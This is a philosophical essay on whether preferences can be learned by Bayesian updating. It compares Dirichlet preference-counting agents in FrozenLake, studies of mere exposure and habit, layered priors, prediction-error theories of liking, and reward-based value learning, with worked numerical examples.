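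Multiplying by p means assuming that outcomes occur in proportion to how much the agent prefers them. This assumption would be harmless if p were a forecast of how often holes turn up. For a preference, it is reasonable only when the agent's behaviour already expresses what it wants. Someone can infer what she likes to eat from a year of her own restaurant bills, because she ordered the meals. But she is finding out what she already wants, which is not value learning in the sense used here. If an agent has no preferences yet, its first ten outcomes depend on the layout of its world and on luck.

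### Holes and Frisbees

Sajid and colleagues tested the rule in a small version of FrozenLake, a standard problem for artificial agents. The lake is a three-by-three grid, and the agent starts in the top left corner. The Frisbee is either at the right-hand end of the middle row or in the middle of the bottom row, and the hole is in the other of those two squares. The agent can't leave either square once it gets there, and it has at most 15 moves.

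In the ordinary version of the task, the designers set the preferences by hand. They gave the good outcome a log preference of 4 and the bad one −4, so the agent expected the Frisbee about 3,000 (e^8) times as much as the hole. This agent averaged 99.88 out of 100 when the Frisbee stayed in one place. An agent with no preferences, and no way to learn any, scored 50.03. It fell into the hole about as often as it reached the Frisbee, because finding either one reveals where the other is and so provides the same information.

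The researchers then let the agent learn. They set every starting count to 5 in the likelihood (the A matrix) and to 1 in the preferences, and introduced the two kinds of learning separately. In the first set-up, which they ran 15 times, the agent had no preferences and could learn only the likelihood. It explored efficiently, as it never revisited a square on its first route and tried new routes in later episodes.

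In the second set-up, the likelihood was fixed and the agent could learn only its preferences. The researchers ran this ten times, for two kinds of outcome. In one, the agent came across the hole first. Because it couldn't climb out, it kept observing the same bad score until its moves ran out, and it learned to prefer that score. Sajid and colleagues describe this agent as concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". In the other, the agent kept ending up with the Frisbee and learned to prefer that.

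Finally, in ten more runs, the agent learned the likelihood and its preferences together. At first every square attracted it, because visiting any of them would reduce its uncertainty. As its preferences became more definite, it explored less, and after five trials it went straight to the hole.

Sajid and colleagues don't regard this as a malfunction, because they define success as learning a consistent set of behaviours and keeping to them, even if an observer thinks the agent should avoid holes. They add that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve, and that being achievable makes these outcomes a basis for its survival. They also think their approach avoids a circularity in reinforcement learning, where people fetch coffee because it is rewarding and the evidence that it is rewarding is that they fetch it.

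The point about survival looks stronger than it is because the hole in the simulation is harmless. Many achievable outcomes are bad for an animal, and thirst is one of the easiest to achieve. Suppose the woman at the tap starts with counts of 9 for being hydrated and 1 for being thirsty, then lives through 30 days of drought. Her counts are now 9 and 31, so her preference for being thirsty is 0.78. Optimistic priors had the same weakness, and storing the preference in a separate matrix does not protect it if the same experiences revise it. The account is also still circular. The agent seeks out the hole because it has often been there, but after the first few episodes, it is often there as a result of seeking it out.

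### Larger worlds

A grid with nine squares might produce odd preferences just because there is so little in it. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, took the counting rule into larger environments with a system they call Pepper. It adds the rule to an agent whose model of the world consists of neural networks. They trained the networks first and then froze them, so any later change in behaviour came from the preferences. After each episode the agent updates its counts:

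new count = old count + learning rate × observation

The observation is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others. One version of Pepper counts kinds of tile, and the other counts the hidden states in the agent's model, which divide the world much more finely.

The first environment was a 16-by-16 frozen lake with holes, a goal and a sub-goal, but no reward signal. Ten agents each had 50 episodes of 50 steps. The map stayed the same in some conditions, and in others it changed every 40, 20 or 10 steps, or at every step. The researchers measured exploration by how far one of an agent's routes was from another at its furthest point. This distance is small if the agent keeps repeating itself.

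| Map | Agents that counted hidden states |
|---|---|
| Constant | Stayed in a small patch and became more certain that they preferred it |
| Changed every 20 steps | Explored most, often travelling far from where they started |
| Changed every step | Settled on two locations and went to the nearer one, whatever the map |

Agents that counted kinds of tile mostly came to prefer neutral ones, which covered much of the map, although some preferred the sub-goal.

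The second environment was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and red and green floor tiles. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, even when the researchers kept rearranging the floor. An agent that started next to a wall stayed there.

This is very close to the dark room, and Pepper starts without the prior expectations that would make such a room surprising. It learns its expectations from the room instead, so the longer it looks at a wall, the more it prefers walls. Sajid and colleagues give three reasons for the result, all of which would also apply to a dark room: the counts for grey rose quickly, the room had few distinct states, and the model predicted them well.

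Another version of the agent forgot its old preferences every five episodes and formed new ones. These agents kept exploring, and their preferences kept changing even when the map stayed the same. Forgetting keeps an agent from getting stuck, but it discards useful preferences along with useless ones.

The researchers say Pepper is unsuitable where someone needs to control what the agent does, as with autonomous vehicles, unless precise preferences are established under supervision. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) lists Pepper alongside a method that learns preferences from simulations of an expert. An expert would presumably keep the agent out of the hole, but only because the expert already prefers the Frisbee.

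### The diner who eats only spaghetti

Junker and colleagues illustrate the problem with this rule by imagining the agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. The agent can't read the menu and doesn't know what it wants. It first orders a different dish every night until it knows what the restaurant serves. It then orders at random and keeps a tally of what it eats. By chance it eats spaghetti slightly more often than the other dishes, so it starts to favour spaghetti, which raises spaghetti's count further. Eventually it concludes that it enjoys spaghetti, and eats nothing else for the rest of its life.

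Whether the diner really ends up like this depends on how decisively it acts on its preferences. Suppose every order reliably brings the right dish, and the diner has nothing left to learn about the menu. The expected free energy of ordering a dish is then ln (1 / preference), so:

probability of ordering a dish ∝ (its count)^precision

If the precision is 1, the diner orders each dish in proportion to its count, a process that probability theorists call Pólya's urn. Each dish's share of the orders eventually settles at a level that depends on early luck. With two dishes that both start with a count of 1, every long-run share of spaghetti from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the precision is greater than 1, an early lead keeps growing, and the diner eventually orders only one dish. Suppose spaghetti has a count of 4 and nine other dishes have 2 each. The diner orders spaghetti 18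 per cent of the time with a precision of 1, and 64 per cent of the time with a precision of 4. So the story works only if the diner's precision is fairly high, but the favourite dish depends on luck in either case.

The main objection is that how often an outcome occurs is different from how much an agent likes it. As Junker and colleagues point out, we like one dish and dislike another because one tastes good and the other doesn't, and counts don't capture that difference. Worse, a bad experience strengthens the agent's preference for it, because the rule only ever adds to counts. If the diner has had 999 good meals and gives food poisoning a count of 1, its preference for food poisoning is 0.001. One night of food poisoning raises the count to 2 and roughly doubles the preference, which falls only when other outcomes occur. The agent can't learn to avoid an experience by having it, so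 the rule predicts the opposite of how the woman whom the tap water made ill responded.

Nor can the rule tell the commuter from the pianist, if both started from the same counts.

Two further objections from Junker and colleagues seem less damaging to me. One is that counting takes many rounds, whereas a single bite is often enough to tell us whether we like something. But the speed depends on the starting counts. If these are 0.1 and 0.1, one observation moves the preference from 0.5 to 1.1 / 1.2, or 0.92. We can choose starting counts that make the rule learn as quickly as we want, although a disgusting bite would still strengthen the preference, just as a delicious one would.

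Some preferences are innate, such as the aversion to pain. A modeller can represent this with unequal starting counts, say 1 for a day with pain and 99 for a day without. But after 300 painful days the counts are 301 and 99, and the agent prefers pain to degree 0.75. People with chronic pain don't come to want it, so the innate count would have to be very large or exempt from updating.

If the diner counted pleasant tastes instead of dishes, had a strong innate preference for those tastes, and learned by Bayesian updating which dishes provide them, it would order sensibly after a few meals. But this learning takes place in the A matrix. The innate preferences in C stay the same, so the counting rule for C contributes nothing.

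Sajid and colleagues could fairly reply that people do acquire preferences that are bad for them. They mention kleptomania as a case where preferences and habits conflict with a person's objective goals. A theory of value learning should allow for such cases, but the counting rule allows for them too easily, because it doesn't make harmful preferences harder to acquire than healthy ones.

### Beliefs and preferences that converge

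Junker and colleagues also argue that the rule removes the advantage of a separate C matrix. They infer that the agent's beliefs and preferences will change together and converge, because in the simulations the same kind of Dirichlet count updates the likelihood and the preferences from the same experience. The diner will like spaghetti and expect it every evening, and it is hard to see how the diner could come to like one thing while expecting another.

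The diner can be quite sure that ordering lasagne would bring lasagne, which is a belief in A, and still have almost no preference for it. C converges instead with the diner's overall expectation of what it will eat, because both follow the frequencies of past meals.

With a fixed preference of 0.9 for red, the agent in the blue world went through the door to a red room 90 per cent of the time. If it instead learns its preferences by counting, starting with counts of 9 for red and 1 for blue, then after 90 sightings of blue the counts are 9 and 91, and its preference for red has fallen to 0.09. When somebody opens the door, it goes through only 9 per cent of the time. Its beliefs about where the door leads are as accurate as before, but it now prefers blue.

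Junker and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. If preferred outcomes are prior beliefs revised by Bayesian updating, the agent can't learn values independently of its beliefs, and the old objections to a theory without desires return. If its preferences don't change in tandem with its beliefs, the agent must somehow weigh the evidence differently for each, and the theory can no longer require all learning to be strictly Bayesian. Proponents of predictive processing would have to give up either some of what they hope to explain or the claim that one rule explains it all.

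The second half of the dilemma needs qualifying, because a Bayesian agent can update two things at different speeds. If the agent's counts had started at 900 for red and 100 for blue, the preference would still be 0.9, and after 90 sightings of blue it would have fallen only to 0.83. This is consistent with Bayes' rule. But larger counts only delay the loss of the preference, which would still fall to 0.09 after 9,000 sightings of blue. They also make the agent just as slow to acquire any new preference.

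A more promising option is to let C learn from only part of the agent's experience. It could count only the outcomes that the agent chose. Like the restaurant bills, these would tell the agent about preferences it already had. Or it could count only the outcomes that turned out well. The diner would then learn to prefer food it had enjoyed, and the woman would learn no preference from a month of thirst. This second rule is much better, but it isn't Bayesian, because whether the preference changes depends on how good the outcome was.

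### Exposure and liking

How often people encounter something affects how much they like it, which weakens the objection that frequency isn't liking, as applied to people. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect, and research on it goes back to Robert Zajonc's 1968 monograph. Simply Psychology's *Mere Exposure Effect* describes his three lines of evidence, which link how often people meet a word to how they evaluate it, how much contact they have with a person to how attractive they find that person, and how familiar a piece of music is to how much they like it.

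*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) reviewed the following twenty years of experiments. *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect* (Montoya, Horton and colleagues, 2017) later analysed 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking rises with exposure at first and then falls, in an upside-down U. The shape depends on the material and the procedure. It appeared for every kind of visual material but not for sounds, and it appeared when exposures were shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute.

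The counting rule fits the first part of the curve of liking against exposure fairly well. If the counts start at 1 and 1 and the same outcome occurs every time, the preference for that outcome rises from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.75 and then 0.80, in shrinking steps. According to Simply Psychology, liking also rises most steeply over the first few exposures and then levels off.

The rule can't produce the fall. A curve with a peak needs a term that works against repetition, as in this invented example, where n is the number of exposures:

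liking = 4 + 0.1n − 0.001n²

Liking rises from 4 to a peak of 6.5 at the fiftieth exposure, then falls back to 4 by the hundredth. Under the counting rule, the hundredth exposure still slightly strengthens the preference. Adding forgetting doesn't produce the decline, because new counts replace the old ones as long as the exposures continue. Junker and colleagues ask whether the diner would eventually get tired of spaghetti, and the meta-analysis suggests that people often get tired of what they see too much of.

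The likely causes of the effect don't support the counting rule either. On one account, repetition makes a thing easier to process, and the pleasure of that ease changes how much people like it. This learning isn't Bayesian, because it is partly driven by pleasure. On another account, people infer that what they meet often is probably safe. That inference is Bayesian, but it produces a belief about consequences, which matters to people because they already want to be safe. On a third, people like frequent things more because these stand out from their rarer competitors. This is the closest of the three to the counting rule, in which a preference is also a share of a total.

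A higher rating does not amount to a final value. Someone may find a tune more pleasant after hearing it ten times in a shop, yet never seek it out. These experiments are good evidence that exposure changes liking, at least for a while, but weak evidence that people acquire goals by exposure alone.

### Repetition and habit

Repetition also builds habits, and a learning rule without any measure of value may fit this kind of learning. Greenstreet and colleagues reported a dopamine signal for it in mice in *Nature* in 2025. The mice had to respond to different sounds with different movements. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, the dopamine that accompanied each movement behaved as an action prediction error. This is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it was expected to take that action in that situation. The researchers manipulated the signal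 and found that it reinforced whatever association the mouse was repeating, independently of reward.

In its simplest form, a rule of this sort changes the strength of the action taken as follows:

new strength = old strength + learning rate × (1 − old strength)

The counting rule has the same form, with a learning rate of 1 divided by the new total. With counts of 9 and 3, another hole moves the preference from 0.75 to 0.75 + (1/13) × 0.25, which equals 10/13, or about 0.77. So something very like counting seems to happen in a mammal's brain.

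The mouse counts something different, though. Its signal strengthens a link between a sound and a movement, whereas the agents on the frozen lake count outcomes and store the result in C, where a planner can use it. If someone put the hole-seeking agent down on an unfamiliar side of the lake, it could work out a new route to the hole. A habit is not flexible in this way. The commuter who sets off for the station on his day off is following an old link between a time of morning and a street, and he would take the same street even if the station had moved overnight.

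Greenstreet and colleagues also found that action prediction errors can't support learning from reward by themselves. They stabilize an association once learning from reward has begun to select it. Without learning from reward, the mice, like the diner, would come to repeat whatever they had happened to do first.

This evidence supports a value-free rule for habits much more than it supports one for preferences. Repetition could explain why the pianist sits down to play at six every evening without thinking about it, but not why she would find another piano if someone sold hers.

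## Other Bayesian accounts of how values are learned

Instead of counting, a defender of Bayesian updating can look for better evidence about what is worth wanting. Three ordinary changes in what people like or want are useful tests of such an account. A woman tries blue cheese for the first time and likes it at once. A student who finds coffee revolting drinks it to stay awake, and a year later she loves the taste so much that she orders decaf in the evening. A teenager wants more than anything to be a famous footballer, but by thirty he doesn't care, although he still thinks fame would be just as he pictured it.

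### Layered priors

In one approach, evolution fixes a few expectations about the body and the animal learns everything else. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, explain how an expectation about blood glucose could make an animal want a burger. Glucose takes minutes or hours to respond to a meal, so the animal can't use it to guide each movement. But the animal can learn that a burger in the mouth leads to a full stomach and later to more glucose. It can then expect to be eating and act to remove the error when it isn't, using this quickly corrected error as a proxy for the slower error in glucose.

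In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2018) arrange goals in levels, and each level sets the preferences of the level below. Their example is a diner deciding whether to have dessert. Hunger makes cake attractive, the belief that she is on a diet makes an apple more attractive than cake, and her birthday makes the cake attractive again.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Her preference for cake over an apple is 0.2 on an ordinary day and 0.9 on her birthday. She has lost track of the date and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that today is her birthday, so her preference for cake is:

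0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

Then she sees on her phone that it is her birthday, and her preference rises to 0.9. Bayesian updating has changed a preference, at least at the level where she chooses a dessert. But her model already contained both preferences, and learning the date only selected one of them, much as the water company's letter did.

A need can also become more urgent because the agent gives more precision to the bodily signals associated with it. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares this with a change in preferences and finds that agents can survive equally well either way, so behaviour alone may not show which has occurred.

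Layers help answer an objection from Gershman and Daw, which Van de Cruys discusses in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*. They argue that if wanting is just expecting, someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket, because wealth would be so unexpected. Van de Cruys replies that the poor person never stopped expecting to be well fed and to provide for her family, and that these expectations favour taking the money. He admits that the theory needs more work to explain the intuitive difference between likely and desired states.

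In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit gives a credence of 0.6 to active inference being a basic design mechanism of the mind, but only 0.1 to Friston's account of goals being complete. He guesses that evolution added goal-directed parts to the predictive hierarchy, each with a "special prior" such as not being hungry. Some parts track a simple bodily variable, while others track something as abstract as social status. The parts compete, so a person's choices may not fit one consistent set of preferences.

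A commenter on Kulveit's post objects that theorists have extended predictive processing to action in several ways, and that at least one of these exactly reproduces ordinary expected-utility planning (choosing the plan with the best average outcome). Under that version, no behaviour could show that an agent had expectations instead of desires. Kulveit does make a bolder prediction, that people will tend to act in ways that prove their models right, even when this leaves them worse off. The commenter suggests testing this on animals that don't live in groups, because social animals may have other reasons for wanting to be proved right. For example, while an animal is pushing an object towards a target, an experimenter could mislead it about where the object is and then correct the mistake. If the animal's predictions work as preferences, it might first push the object to where it had thought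 the object was. But it might also do this just because it knows the route from there.

The layered approach easily explains the blue cheese example. The woman's body needs fat and salt, and one bite is enough to teach her that this cheese supplies them. The approach also explains why the student drinks coffee before an exam, but not why she orders decaf, which she knows won't keep her awake.

The footballer may have wanted fame as a route to status and then found another route. Many people probably outgrow goals this way, and Bayesian updating would be enough to explain it. But suppose he still believes that football would bring him more status than his job does, but no longer cares about status. A fixed prior for status can't explain that. If the prior weakened as he got older, the change came from maturing, not learning.

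### Drift and competing preferences

*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for keeping preferences fixed. If they could change with experience, they would gradually move towards whatever states were most likely, even ones that were bad for the agent's survival. The Dirichlet rule had this effect on the woman who lived through a drought.

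One commenter replies that in active inference only the deepest priors, such as those for body temperature, need to stay fixed, and the layers above them can change.

This compromise works if drift in a higher layer would harm the body. An animal that drifted towards eating sand would soon be hungry, and the error from hunger would push it back towards food. But no bodily error corrects a drift from tea to coffee, or from football to chess. Preferences like these must either follow frequency, which brings back all the problems of counting, or depend on some other measure of what is worth having.

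The post mainly proposes that people have several sets of preferences. It addresses reward hacking, which here means satisfying one's own internal measure of a goal without achieving the goal. In its example, Alice wants to be successful, and she avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would make her feel less successful. But she also wants her friend to think she is successful, and her friend might look down on her for not trying. According to the post, she may choose each action by one of these two sets of priors, picked at random in proportion to how far she identifies with it. If she identifies 70 per cent with feeling successful and 30 per cent with impressing her friend, she has a 30 per cent chance of applying. This makes her inconsistent, but it also keeps her from relying entirely on a bad measure of success.

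A commenter doubts this and suggests that people avoid fooling themselves because they care about the real thing. The post's author agrees that people fool themselves all the time and says the puzzle is why they don't do it to the point of death.

Competing sets of preferences could explain the footballer quite well. He always had some preference for a quiet life, and over the years he came to identify with it more. The post suggests that the proportions changed because ideas compete for a person's attention, which may be true but isn't a Bayesian rule. If the proportions changed by Bayes' rule, they would drift as well. Suppose one set of preferences gives quiet evenings a probability of 0.8, another gives them 0.2, and he starts out identifying equally with both. After five quiet evenings, the odds in favour of the first set are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1. He would come to love quiet evenings even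 if he had stayed at home only because nobody invited him out.

### Values as something to find out

People often talk as if they can be wrong about what they want. The footballer, for example, might say he only thought he wanted to be famous. This suggests another Bayesian account, in which a person's values are a hidden quantity that they form beliefs about, using reward (the pleasure or disgust they feel) as evidence.

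Suppose the woman with the blue cheese begins with a probability of 0.3 that she values it. If she does, the first bite will be pleasant with a probability of 0.9. If she doesn't, it will be pleasant with a probability of only 0.2. The bite is pleasant, so Bayes' rule gives:

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.66

An unpleasant bite would have lowered the probability to 0.05. Unlike counting, then, this rule learns to avoid what is nasty.

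It can also discount a misleading reaction. Suppose she knows that she flinches at anything mouldy, and that this flinch makes an unpleasant first bite likely whether she values the cheese (0.9) or not (0.95). An unpleasant bite then lowers the probability that she values it only from 0.30 to 0.29, because the flinch explains most of her disgust. This seems realistic, since people do keep trying a food when they think their first reaction was just squeamishness.

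A critic can object that a disappointing experience teaches us about the thing and not about our values. Someone who looks forward to dinner at a famous restaurant and finds the food bland has learned about the food, but she likes well-seasoned food as much as before. The first bite of cheese faces the same objection as the first sip of mineral water, since the woman may only have discovered that the cheese has a flavour she already liked.

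The coffee example raises a different problem. With the same numbers, ten revolting cups would make the student almost certain that she didn't value coffee, and it would take about fifteen pleasant cups to bring the probability that she did back above a half. Her beliefs would eventually match her taste, but updating wouldn't explain why her taste had changed, just as it didn't explain why the water came to taste revolting. The same is true of the footballer if his values really changed.

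The account is more powerful if a person's beliefs about her values guide her choices. The woman then uses her estimate of 0.66 to choose between cheeses, and a number that a planner uses to rank outcomes functions as a preference. Updating the estimate changes what she pursues, even if there is no hidden value that the estimate could match.

Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors (2022), in *Preferences need inferences*, defend a similar view, though their evidence is mainly behavioural. They think a person can infer a preference as the hidden cause of what she feels and does. Children copy their parents' routines first, and only later conclude that they must like those routines. In experiments, people prefer something more strongly after choosing it, even when the experimenter has secretly manipulated the choice. If these people had no earlier preference, they may have inferred one by mistake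 and then acted on it. Familiarity or extra attention could also explain the effect.

This gives the Bayesian a better answer to the case of the commuter and the pianist than counting did. The commuter knows that her job requires her to take the train whether she likes it or not, so she learns almost nothing about her values from ten years of journeys. The pianist could once explain her playing in a similar way, because she played to please her father. After his death, she might think that she would play on a given evening with a probability of 0.8 if she valued music for itself and 0.1 if she didn't. Each evening she plays then multiplies the odds that she values music for itself by eight.

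Something must still make her play on the first few evenings, before she has much evidence, and habit could do that. But she might also attribute all her playing to habit and infer nothing about her values. What she learns depends on how likely she thinks she would be to play out of habit alone, so the answer to the puzzle now depends on the likelihood.

The likelihood matters just as much when the evidence is pleasure. Suppose an ascetic reverses the woman's two probabilities for the cheese because he thinks pleasure is usually a sign that something is worthless. He takes the same pleasant bite and lowers his estimate from 0.3 to 0.09, following Bayes' rule as carefully as she did. We can check two thermometers that disagree by putting both in melting ice, but neither of these people can compare pleasure with value directly. They could learn which foods are pleasant from evidence, but not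 that pleasure counts in a food's favour unless they already made some assumption about how evidence relates to value.

### Liking as a fall in prediction error

Van de Cruys, Bervoets and Moors also try to explain liking without any separate reward. They propose that pleasure comes from a fall in prediction error. On their account, a puzzle that suddenly makes sense produces a lot of pleasure because the error drops quickly, while familiar wallpaper produces very little even though its error is low.

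In his earlier paper, Van de Cruys defines affective valence (how good or bad an experience feels) as the rate of change of prediction error, with falling error feeling good and rising error feeling bad. He then adds an expected rate, because people reduce errors all day long, for example when they walk down a street, without feeling much about it. In a simple form:

valence = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

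Suppose someone listens repeatedly to a difficult piece of music and expects her error to fall by 2 units each time. These numbers are invented:

| Hearing | Error | Fall since the last hearing | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

She is frustrated at first, then enjoys the piece as she begins to follow it, and is bored by the fifth hearing. This matches the upside-down U that Montoya and colleagues found between exposure and liking, which the counting rule couldn't produce. The numbers show only that the theory can produce this curve. If the errors changed differently over the hearings, it could also produce a steady decline in liking.

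Van de Cruys and colleagues say that direct evidence for the theory is still scarce, partly because it is hard to measure someone's prediction errors from moment to moment. They cite a 2020 study by Blain and Rutledge, which separated the size of rewards from success in learning and linked positive feelings to the learning. Van de Cruys also describes an experiment by Schouppe and colleagues with Stroop tasks, in which the name of a colour may be printed in ink of another colour. People found the mismatched words unpleasant, but felt better after solving them than after solving the matching ones. Monkeys will also work for a cue that reduces their uncertainty about a coming reward, even though the cue doesn't change the reward. These results are good evidence that reducing uncertainty can be pleasant, but much weaker evidence that all pleasure consists in reducing uncertainty.

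The student's coffee fits this theory better than the others. At first the coffee tastes confusingly bitter, but as she learns to tell its flavours apart, her prediction errors fall and she enjoys it. The theory implies that her pleasure should fade once she has nothing left to learn, yet many people enjoy the same coffee for decades. For art, Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that Picasso's distorted faces continue to surprise us because looking at them doesn't change our expectations about ordinary faces. It is less clear what would keep surprising someone about her usual coffee. Perhaps each morning's thirst provides a new error to reduce, but water would reduce that error equally well.

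The theory has even more trouble explaining the first bite of cheese, because two unfamiliar cheeses can be equally surprising and equally easy to get used to, even though one is delicious and the other is vile. To explain the difference, the theory has to appeal to expectations about the body. Van de Cruys already does this for pain, which can be perfectly predictable and still violate a built-in expectation that the body will be intact.

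As for the footballer, people often lose interest in a goal when they stop making progress, or once they have mastered it. The theory predicts both, but it doesn't explain why someone would stop caring while still improving faster than he expected.

Liking something is also different from wanting it. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that people can learn which activities reduce error at a good rate and then seek them out, which is how they explain our interest in art. Bayesian updating can account for this learning, but it makes art a means to reducing error. If the pleasure itself strengthened a person's preference for art, she could come to want it for its own sake. The size of the change would then depend partly on how good the experience was, so the rule wouldn't be Bayesian. Van de Cruys and colleagues don't commit to pleasure having this effect, and they allow that appreciation could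 be "epiphenomenal", a by-product with no effects of its own.

### What the accounts take as given

Every Bayesian learner must start with a prior and a likelihood, so taking something as given is not a fault in these accounts. The important question is whether the starting point already includes a standard for what is good, and whether experience can change that standard.

With layered priors, evolution supplies the standard, which is a set of expectations about the body. Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that evolution couldn't have specified in advance everything that people should find rewarding, since members of the same species can grow up to live as hunter-gatherers or to shop in supermarkets. This is a good reason to leave the upper layers open to learning, but it doesn't supply a rule for tastes that make no difference to the body.

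If values are a hidden quantity, the likelihood sets the standard for what counts as evidence about them, and people can learn part of it. For example, someone may learn that pleasure is a poor guide when she is drunk, because she regrets so much the next morning. But to correct pleasure by regret, she must already take regret as a sign that something was bad.

In the error-reduction theory, more of the standard can be learned. Van de Cruys thinks people learn the expected rate at least partly from experience, although genes may contribute. In the table, the listener was disappointed by a fall of 1 because she expected a fall of 2. If a run of difficult pieces lowered her expected fall to 0.5, she would enjoy the same progress. Bayesian updating would then have changed how much she liked something without changing the thing itself or her beliefs about its effects. I think this is the best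 case in these accounts for a Bayesian change in liking, although she still doesn't learn that falling error is good.

A defender could accept all this and say that people have only a few final values, all innate, and want everything else as a means to them. The pianist is a problem for this view. Suppose someone offered her a chess course that would give her just as much progress, comfort and company as the piano does. If she wanted music only for those things, she should be willing to swap. If she refuses, and can't name anything else that music gives her, she seems to want it for itself.

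The idea that she inferred this value from her own playing fits her refusal. But it assumes that believing she values music is enough to make her look for a piano, and people can sincerely believe they value exercise and still not do any.

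## Learning values from reward

A run that leaves someone feeling wonderful can make her want another, whatever she believes about her values. Reinforcement learning is the study of how agents learn from such consequences. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas explains that the field separates reward from value. Reward is how desirable a state or action is in itself, and value is the total future reward the agent expects from it. Drinking coffee may be rewarding. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it still has value because it leads to the coffee.

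### One bad glass of water

The simplest rule for learning a value is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. Suppose the woman at the tap values its water at 1, because every glass so far has given her a reward of 1. Then one glass makes her sick and scores −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new value is:

1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0

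The value falls to 0 after a single glass. She still knows where the tap is, how to turn it on and what will come out, because the rule doesn't change those beliefs.

A month of drought has no such effect. She doesn't drink, so no reward from drinking can differ from what she expected, and water keeps its value of 1. Walking to a dry well would lose value, as it should. This fits the principle that it would be wrong to change a desire simply because it is frustrated, which Lauria and Deonna (2017) mention in *The Nature of Desire* when they explain direction of fit. Klein's argument requires a rule that revises a motivating state when an action turns out to be undesirable and otherwise leaves it alone, and here the reward rule does both.

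It can also explain why an aversion lasts. If tap water is worth 0 to her and bottled water 0.8, and she always picks the option she values more, she never drinks from the tap again, so she never gets the good glass that would raise its value. If a friend served her the cleaned-up tap water without telling her, and it gave her a reward of 1, its value would rise from 0 to 0.5.

Under this rule, however, the letter from the water company doesn't change the value of tap water. Reading about contamination isn't drinking, so there is no new reward for drinking and the value stays at 1. The letter might be unpleasant to read, but that would only lower the value of opening letters. The reward rule might therefore explain the lasting aversion, but not the example that Klein and Junker and colleagues use.

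Many rewards also arrive at the end of a long series of actions. Haas describes a version of the rule, temporal-difference learning, that doesn't wait for the end. If Monday's forecast gives rain on Saturday a 90 per cent chance and Tuesday's gives it 60 per cent, the learner lowers Monday's forecast straight away. For values, leaving out any discount for delay, the error becomes:

error = reward + value of the next state − value of the present state

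For someone new to coffee, grinding the beans and drinking the coffee both start with a value of 0, and drinking gives a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of drinking rises to 0.5 on the first morning. On the second, grinding leads to something worth 0.5, so its own value rises to 0.25. By the third, drinking is worth 0.75, so grinding rises to 0.5. If the coffee then turned foul, she would still be fairly keen to grind beans the next day, because the value of grinding falls only after the value of drinking has fallen.

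### What is not Bayesian about it

The two people with identical models who drank from the same spring might both start from a value of 1. If the water gives one a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, the first person's value stays at 1 and the second's drops to 0. The −1 is a target for the value, not evidence for a proposition. If every later glass also gave a reward of −1, the value would move towards −1 and stay there. The value isn't a degree of belief either, since it could be −3 or 12.

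The Bayesian reply was that pleasure is itself an observation, which here means a noisy measurement of how rewarding the water is on average. If the woman's estimate has a mean of 1 and a precision of 1, and the bad glass counts as a reading of −1 with a precision of 1, Bayes' rule gives:

(1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 0

Bayesian models can do things that a simple reward-learning rule can't. *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Gershman and Niv, 2015) uses hierarchical Bayesian inference to estimate the value of an option that nobody has tried. For example, if four springs in a town have all given rewards of about 0.9, a person can expect something similar from the fifth, because she has learned about the town's springs in general.

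So the arithmetic doesn't decide the matter. But the estimator takes the rewards as given. Someone or something has already scored the glass at −1, and Bayes' rule only gives the expected reward from the next one. An agent whose body scored sickness at +1 would update just as correctly, then look for more bad water. An agent using this estimator also prefers more reward to less from the start, and nothing it learns changes this. As in the letter case, the agent has one fixed final value and a growing set of beliefs about how to satisfy it.

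This answer also causes trouble for the reward rule. If value means expected reward, as Haas defines it, the simple rule is a rough way of estimating a fact and teaches only how to get reward. To change what someone wants for its own sake, reward would have to shape her preferences without being her goal. A good evening at the piano, for example, would make her want to play for its own sake, not just teach her that playing brings reward.

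Philosophers who connect desire with reward disagree about where the learning happens. Timothy Schroeder, who has a chapter in Lauria and Deonna's collection, holds that to want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, meaning that the thought or perception of it helps to drive the brain's reward learning. On his theory, these final desires are among the rewards from which learned values derive, and the rule that updates those values doesn't explain how a person acquires a new final desire. The title of Peter Railton's chapter, "Learning as an Inherent Dynamic of Belief and Desire", places learning within desire itself. If that is right, a bad glass could always have corrected the woman's desire for water. Lauria and Deonna are more cautious than either, and list the idea that the reward system is the key to desire among the "dogmas" they want philosophers to re-examine.

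### Dopamine and the success of separate values

The philosopher Matteo Colombo has made the best-known empirical case for keeping values apart from probabilities. According to the subtitle of his chapter *Social motivation in computational neuroscience* (2017), the Humean theory of motivation is false if brains are prediction machines. Junker and colleagues cite him for an argument in the other direction, that the experimental success of reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory gives the Humean theory some support because both represent probabilities and values independently.

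The main evidence comes from dopamine. According to Haas, work in the mid-1990s showed that temporal-difference learning closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things go better or worse than expected. Economists who study the brain have also used choices to measure values that people would struggle to report. When they attach a more demanding mental task to a larger sum of money, people value the offer less, and the size of the drop measures, in money, how much they want to avoid the effort.

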